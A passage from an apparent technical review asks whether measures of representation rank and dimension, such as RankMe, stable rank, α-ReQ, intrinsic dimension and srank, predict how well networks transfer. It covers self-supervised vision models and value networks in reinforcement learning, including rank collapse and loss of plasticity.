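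RankMe also did poorly on self-supervised networks, which it was designed for. Among the 32 tested, its correlation with accuracy was significant on only two of the six datasets. Stable rank did better, with significant positive correlations on all six, from 0.37 to 0.89. The test breaks two of Garrido and colleagues' conditions, because it uses representations instead of embeddings and mixes training methods, but anyone choosing a network from a public library would have to break them too.

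α-ReQ came out worst. Its overall correlations were insignificant on almost all datasets, and the estimated slope depends on which part of the spectrum the researcher fits. If α = 1 were ideal, accuracy should rise with α among networks below 1. On CIFAR-100, ImageNet and Places-365, a collection of scene photographs, it fell.

Intrinsic dimension was the most consistent predictor, with lower values accompanying better heads on all six datasets. It was less reliable within model families, and for ResNets it was not a significant predictor on four of the six datasets. It also worked better for images of objects than for scenes or satellite images.

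This result and Chou and colleagues' finding that higher dimension goes with better transfer can both hold for one network, although they seem to contradict each other. The two studies measured different quantities on different images. Chou and colleagues measured the clouds of the original classes, before seeing the new task, while Arputharaj and colleagues measured the representations of the new dataset that the head had to classify. A network that still distinguishes many kinds of dog after learning the class "dog" has a high-dimensional cloud for that class. Given a dataset of dog breeds, the same network might place each breed in a tight clump, which could give a low intrinsic dimension. Neither study measured both quantities.

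### A rank that rises while the representation gets worse

A measure that ranks finished networks correctly could still be misleading when used to track a single training run. This is hard to check on natural images because nobody knows what the network should have learned at each point. Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, instead used synthetic images generated from three known quantities, two describing a pattern's shape and one its energy. Kakati trained small vision transformers with LeJEPA, a self-supervised method, and fitted ridge heads at regular checkpoints to recover the three quantities from the frozen representation. The score was the average share of variation in these quantities that the heads explained on new images.

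In nine of ten runs, the score rose, then dropped abruptly and did not return to its peak. Over the same period, the training loss kept falling and RankMe rose. Kakati examined 13 declining runs, including four with a wider projector. RankMe rose in all 13, and in 11 it still rose after subtracting the mean. Almost every declining run lost the same combination of the three quantities, while other combinations stayed readable, so a spectrum can become more even while one useful direction weakens.

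Choosing checkpoints by RankMe therefore worked badly. In every declining run, it selected a checkpoint at or after the start of the drop, and the median loss in score was 0.21, the same as from keeping the last checkpoint. LiDAR also selected a checkpoint at or after the start of the drop in all but one of these runs, with the same median loss. α-ReQ tended to choose early checkpoints, which lost little in the declining runs but had lower accuracy in runs that did not decline.

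The evidence comes from one image generator, small networks and a simplified training recipe. A masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of an image, did not decline on the same images, and neither did LeJEPA when the two views shared only part of their shape information. Kakati's result doesn't show how often such declines happen in practice, but it does show that RankMe can rise while a network loses what it has learned. A falling rank is still a useful warning of collapse, the failure these measures were designed to catch.

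### Language models

Chou and colleagues tested only image classifiers, as did Arputharaj and colleagues, and both groups leave other kinds of data to future work. Rank sweeps on language models, such as those of Njaradi and colleagues, show which components help a head on a given model, but they don't test whether a single dimensionality score per model predicts which model transfers best.

Massive activations would distort such a test. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units, one component holds 99.7% of the variance, as in Qwen-2.5-7B when the first token is excluded, and the other 999 share the rest equally. The participation ratio is then 1.01 and RankMe is about 154. Without the dominant component, both would be 999, so that one component would largely determine the model's ranking.

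## Does it predict the performance of value networks in reinforcement learning?

Some networks have to cope with a changing task during their original training. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. A *value network* estimates the total future reward, or return, that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s. Its last layer is a linear head, so the estimate is $Q(s,a) = w^\top \phi(s,a)$, where φ is the representation and w holds the head's weights. Many agents train this network by *bootstrapping*, which means that its own earlier estimates supply the training targets:

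$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s', a').$$

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. If r = 1, γ = 0.99 and the best old estimate for s′ is 10, the target is 10.9. If that estimate later rises to 12, the target for the same action becomes 12.88. The head has to keep fitting these changing targets, and it may not be able to if the representation varies along few directions.

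Rank correlates with performance among value networks that share an algorithm and a type of unit. In these networks, a collapse to very low rank usually accompanies poor scores. The correlation mostly disappears across a wider range of networks.

### The collapse in deep Q-learning

In 2020, Kumar and colleagues tracked srank, the number of largest singular values needed to make up 99% of the total, in the last hidden layer of value networks trained on small grid mazes, Atari games and simulated robots. In offline training, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience, srank fell after an initial learning period in all three settings. On Atari it often ended between 20 and 100 in a layer of 512 units, and four times as much data did not prevent the fall. Scores generally fell with srank. In online training, where the agent gathers its own data, taking more gradient steps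 per step of play made srank collapse earlier and scores worse.

The true optimal values can be computed in the mazes, so Kumar and colleagues fitted a linear head on φ to them at different points in training. The error rose steadily as srank fell, and by the end of training the head could not predict the true values at all.

The collapse still occurred when they restarted the network from random weights before each round of fitting, and when they kept the agent's policy fixed. It did not occur when they trained the network on returns the agent had observed, which suggests that bootstrapping causes it.

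Their explanation combines two effects. Gradient descent in a deep network strengthens directions that are already strong. In a simplified N-layer network without nonlinear functions, a singular value σ of the representation changes at a rate proportional to $\sigma^{2-2/(N-1)}$, times a factor for how much the loss depends on that direction. With five layers, a direction ten times as strong as another grows about 32 times as fast if the loss depends equally on both. Bootstrapping then compounds the effect, because each round takes its targets from a network that is already a little simpler.

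A second model treats each round as a smoothed regression. The estimates after k rounds are

$$Q_k = A\,(I + S + S^2 + \dots + S^{k-1})\,R,$$

where R holds the rewards, A does the smoothing, and S combines A with the discount and the move to the next state. If S multiplies one direction by 0.9 and another by 0.1, the sum in brackets gives both a weight of 1 after one round. After ten rounds the weights are 6.5 and 1.1, and in the limit they are 10 and 1.1. The srank of this sum therefore tends to fall.

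Neither model is conclusive. With almost no smoothing, the same sum converges to the *correct* values and its spectrum becomes uneven along the way, so a task can require an uneven spectrum. The argument for compounding in the first model assumes that gradient descent acts like an explicit penalty on srank.

Kumar and colleagues also tried to prevent the collapse by penalising the difference between the squares of the representation's largest and smallest singular values, $\sigma_{\max}^2 - \sigma_{\min}^2$. In offline training on 5% of the Atari data, the penalty improved the standard algorithm DQN on all 16 games, with a median gain of 74.5%. It improved CQL, an algorithm designed for offline data, on 11 of 16 games, with a median gain of 14.1%. In online training, it raised the median score of one algorithm by 20.6% but lowered DQN's by 11.5%. They concluded that the penalty addresses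 only a symptom. Doubling every activation leaves srank unchanged but quadruples the penalty, so some of the benefit may come from keeping activations small rather than from preserving rank.

### A broader sweep

Kumar and colleagues' results could be read as evidence that low rank causes poor performance, though they did not claim this. Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) tested the idea in *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL*, using Atari, a set of small diagnostic tasks called bsuite, and the 3D environment DeepMind Lab. They used the same srank and threshold.

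In a narrow sweep on Atari, with one offline algorithm, one small batch size and several learning rates, agents with higher rank scored higher. With more models and a wider range of settings, the correlation disappeared and almost reversed. Some agents with a collapsed rank scored as well as the best in the narrow sweep, while others with a high rank scored badly. Several single changes also affected rank and score differently.

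| Change | Rank | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the recorded player instead of Q-learning | much higher | lower |
| Adding a strong self-supervised loss | no collapse | lower |
| Training on half the data instead of all of it | sometimes higher | lower on some games |
| Switching a trained agent to observed returns from another agent's play | rises | falls |

The last row qualifies the earlier finding about bootstrapping. Training on observed returns again kept the rank up, but it did not stop the score from falling. The rank also collapsed in imitation learning, which uses no bootstrapping, when the learning rate was high enough.

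The relationship between rank and performance depended strongly on the activation function. Gulcehre and colleagues compared DQN agents above and below the 25th percentile of rank on two games. With ReLU units, the higher-rank agents' normalised scores were better by 0.079 on Asterix and 1.654 on Gravitar. With tanh units, which squash their input to between −1 and 1, the differences were −0.014 and 0.028. Switching from ReLU to tanh raised the final rank by about 67, and cutting the learning rate tenfold lowered it by about 54. No other change they tested changed the rank by more than about 15.

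Dead units explain much of this. High learning rates killed many ReLU units, and the number of dead units correlated strongly with the final rank.

They describe three phases in offline DQN with ReLU units. In the first, the rank collapses within a handful of updates, sometimes to below 10, and this does no harm. In the second, it rises as the agent learns behaviour that earns high scores. In the third, which does not always occur, the rank collapses again, often to 1, and the score often collapses too. A low rank can therefore mean that an agent has barely started learning or that it has trained for too long. Across twelve learning rates, the rank was low at both ends of the range and highest in the middle.

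This limits the use of rank for choosing an agent without letting it play. Gulcehre and colleagues picked the learning rate with the highest rank and measured the regret, which is how far the chosen agent falls short of the best one. (The paper's definition reverses the scale, but its discussion treats lower values as better.) After 2 million training steps, the regret was 0.24, against 0.45 for picking the agent with the fewest dead units. After 20 million steps, picking by rank was worse, with a regret of 0.40 against 0.25.

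The two studies disagree mainly because they compared different sets of networks. In a sweep that varies only the learning rate of a ReLU network, too high a rate kills units, which lowers both the rank and the score. The resulting correlation describes the effect of the learning rate and will fail for networks whose rank differs for some other reason, such as a different activation function. Any correlation over a small family of models carries this risk, including those for Yadav's eight language encoders. More runs do not remove it if they all vary the same few settings.

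### A bound for linear value heads

The opposite recommendation, that a representation should have a *low* effective dimension, comes from a theoretical paper. Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Generalization of Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, bound the error of a linear value head fitted by least squares. Their effective dimension is not a component count. Suppose there are S states, and their representations form the rows of a matrix Φ with k independent columns. Fitting a head to all S states turns the vector of targets into a vector of predictions by multiplying it by a projection matrix P. Its diagonal entry $P_{ii}$, between 0 and 1, is the weight that state i's own target has in state i's prediction. The definition is

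$$d_{\text{eff}} = S \max_i P_{ii}.$$

The diagonal entries add up to k, so $d_{\text{eff}}$ lies between k and S. If the only feature is constant across states, every prediction is the average of all the targets, and $d_{\text{eff}}$ is 1. If the only feature is nonzero in just one state, $d_{\text{eff}}$ is S, because nothing the head learns about that state applies to any other.

Let E be the error of the best possible head on this representation, n the number of states with known returns, and σ² the noise in those returns. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the head's excess error is with high probability at most

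$$E\left(1 + \frac{d_{\text{eff}}}{n}\right) + \frac{\sigma^2 k}{n} + \frac{d_{\text{eff}}}{n^2}\,E_{\max},$$

where $E_{\max}$ is the best head's largest squared error on any state. The middle term is the familiar cost of estimating k weights. The effective dimension multiplies only the errors of the best head, so it drops out of the formula if the representation can express the values exactly. It also sets how many labelled states the theorem needs. For 512 features, the lowest possible $d_{\text{eff}}$ and 95% confidence, that is about 45,000.

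Unlike srank or k90, $d_{\text{eff}}$ does not change under an invertible linear map of the features. In one of Le Lan and colleagues' experiments, two environments, a 20 × 20 grid and the same grid with opposite edges joined, had nearly the same spectrum but different effective dimensions. The features were the top k singular vectors of a table of how often an agent starting in each state would visit the others. Heads fitted to 300 sampled states had clearly lower error on the joined grid, where $d_{\text{eff}}$ was close to k, than on the ordinary grid, where it was larger.

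Le Lan and colleagues estimated $d_{\text{eff}}$ for the 512-unit layer of five agents on 60 Atari games, using 32,768 recorded states. Ranking the agents from lowest to highest $d_{\text{eff}}$ gave the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest score, but five agents is a very small sample. They also added a penalty on the length of the representation vectors to an offline agent, which improved its returns on 17 games. The penalty lowered $d_{\text{eff}}$ for most of training, but it also prevented the loss of rank that Kumar and colleagues had observed, so Le Lan and colleagues could not say which change helped.

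The two recommendations are compatible, because a representation can use all 512 directions and still have a $d_{\text{eff}}$ near 512 if no state stands apart from the rest. But the theorem doesn't cover bootstrapping, because it assumes a fixed representation and targets that are observed returns with independent noise.

### Loss of plasticity: cause, symptom or neither?

Researchers now mostly discuss rank collapse as part of *loss of plasticity*, a network's declining ability to fit new targets, and they usually treat it as a symptom. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024) separates "drivers", such as changing data and targets, from "pathologies", the internal states that accompany lost plasticity. It lists rank collapse, dead units and growing weights as pathologies, and reports that the causal relation between dead units and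 rank collapse is unclear.

Earlier work attributed more of the loss of plasticity to rank. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) trained networks on long sequences of tasks and found that the entropy rank fell along with plasticity. It suggested that each task leaves behind a low-rank solution, which is a poor starting point for the next task, and concluded that rank partially explains the loss of plasticity.

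*Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) put that idea to a harder test with 128 DQN agents on simple tasks built from image collections. The researchers regularly paused training, copied the network, and trained the copy for 2,000 steps on random new targets, using the remaining loss as a direct measure of plasticity. Feature rank correlated positively with plasticity under some reward structures and negatively under others, and all the correlations were weak. The paper therefore rules out rank as a robust cause. The change of sign does rule out an effect that is the same everywhere, but rank could still matter under particular conditions. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) cautions against trusting such correlations within a single run, because any two quantities that drift steadily during training will look related.

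Some papers from 2025 still report that rank and performance fall together. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) found this when one agent learned several Atari games at once. *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* (2025) found that its method kept the rank higher, but checked only three games, all chosen because the method had already improved scores on them. However, in *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning with Adaptive Linearity Injection* (2025), networks with CReLU units, which output both the positive and the negative part of their input, had the highest srank in every setting, including those where they lost much of their plasticity. Late in 2025, *AltNet* still described the precise cause of plasticity loss as unknown. The benchmark library *Plasticine* (2025) includes srank among its metrics, under the name "stable rank".

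Two recent theories do give rank a causal role, but for a different matrix. Prakash, He and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, attribute loss of plasticity to the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss function. When most of its eigenvalues shrink to nearly zero, gradient descent can make progress in only a few directions. To help prevent this, they keep the feature rank high and penalise large weights, a combination that matched or beat existing methods.

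In *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) point to a loss of rank in the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that records how similarly the network's output responds to weight changes for each pair of inputs. The head contributes the similarity between the two inputs' representations, and the other layers' contributions can raise the matrix's rank but never lower it. The kernel can therefore have full rank even when the representation has few directions. They also describe a second mechanism that does not involve rank. After k episodes, new experience makes up only a fraction 1/k of the stored data, so the gradient it produces shrinks. Sampling recent experience more often improved agents on several benchmarks.

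*Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that rank can collapse without training failing. It reports 612 training runs on simulated robots, with value networks 2,048 units wide and 2 to 16 gradient updates per step of experience. On the HalfCheetah robot at 16 updates, the rank collapsed and more than three quarters of the units were nearly inactive, yet the agents kept improving throughout the 60,000-step experiment. Collapse may still have hurt performance, because agents whose value networks were periodically reset ended ahead in all six paired runs.

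Runaway growth of the value estimates distinguished the failing runs. On two other robots, where only some runs diverged, Bu and colleagues tried to predict after 15,000 steps which runs would diverge by step 80,000. The table gives the AUROC of these predictions, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Measure at step 15,000 | Walker2d (64 runs) | Ant (32 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the value estimates | 0.78 | 0.98 |
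| Fall in rank since learning began | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Share of inactive units | 0.38 | 0.37 |

The fall in rank predicted divergence about as well as the growth in value estimates did, so it is a usable warning sign in these two settings. In 24 runs that Bu and colleagues logged more closely, the rank departed from its baseline in only 14, typically 500 steps after the value estimates began to climb. This order suggests that the fall in rank is more likely a symptom of divergence than a cause.

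Keeping the rank high did not guarantee good returns either. On Walker2d, layer normalisation, which rescales the activations within each layer, kept the rank high. None of the 32 runs with it diverged, while 17 of the 32 matching runs without it did. But in the 15 pairs where neither run diverged, the median return was 85 with normalisation and 252 without.

Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, list low effective rank as a sign of lost capacity, but measure plasticity directly by how quickly a network can fit small random changes to its own outputs. They trained agents on three simulated robots with noisy sensors and actions. Periodic resets helped on the two harder tasks, and their advantage grew with sensor noise. In the most difficult settings, the main failure was again diverging value estimates, and gradual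 loss of plasticity played a smaller part.
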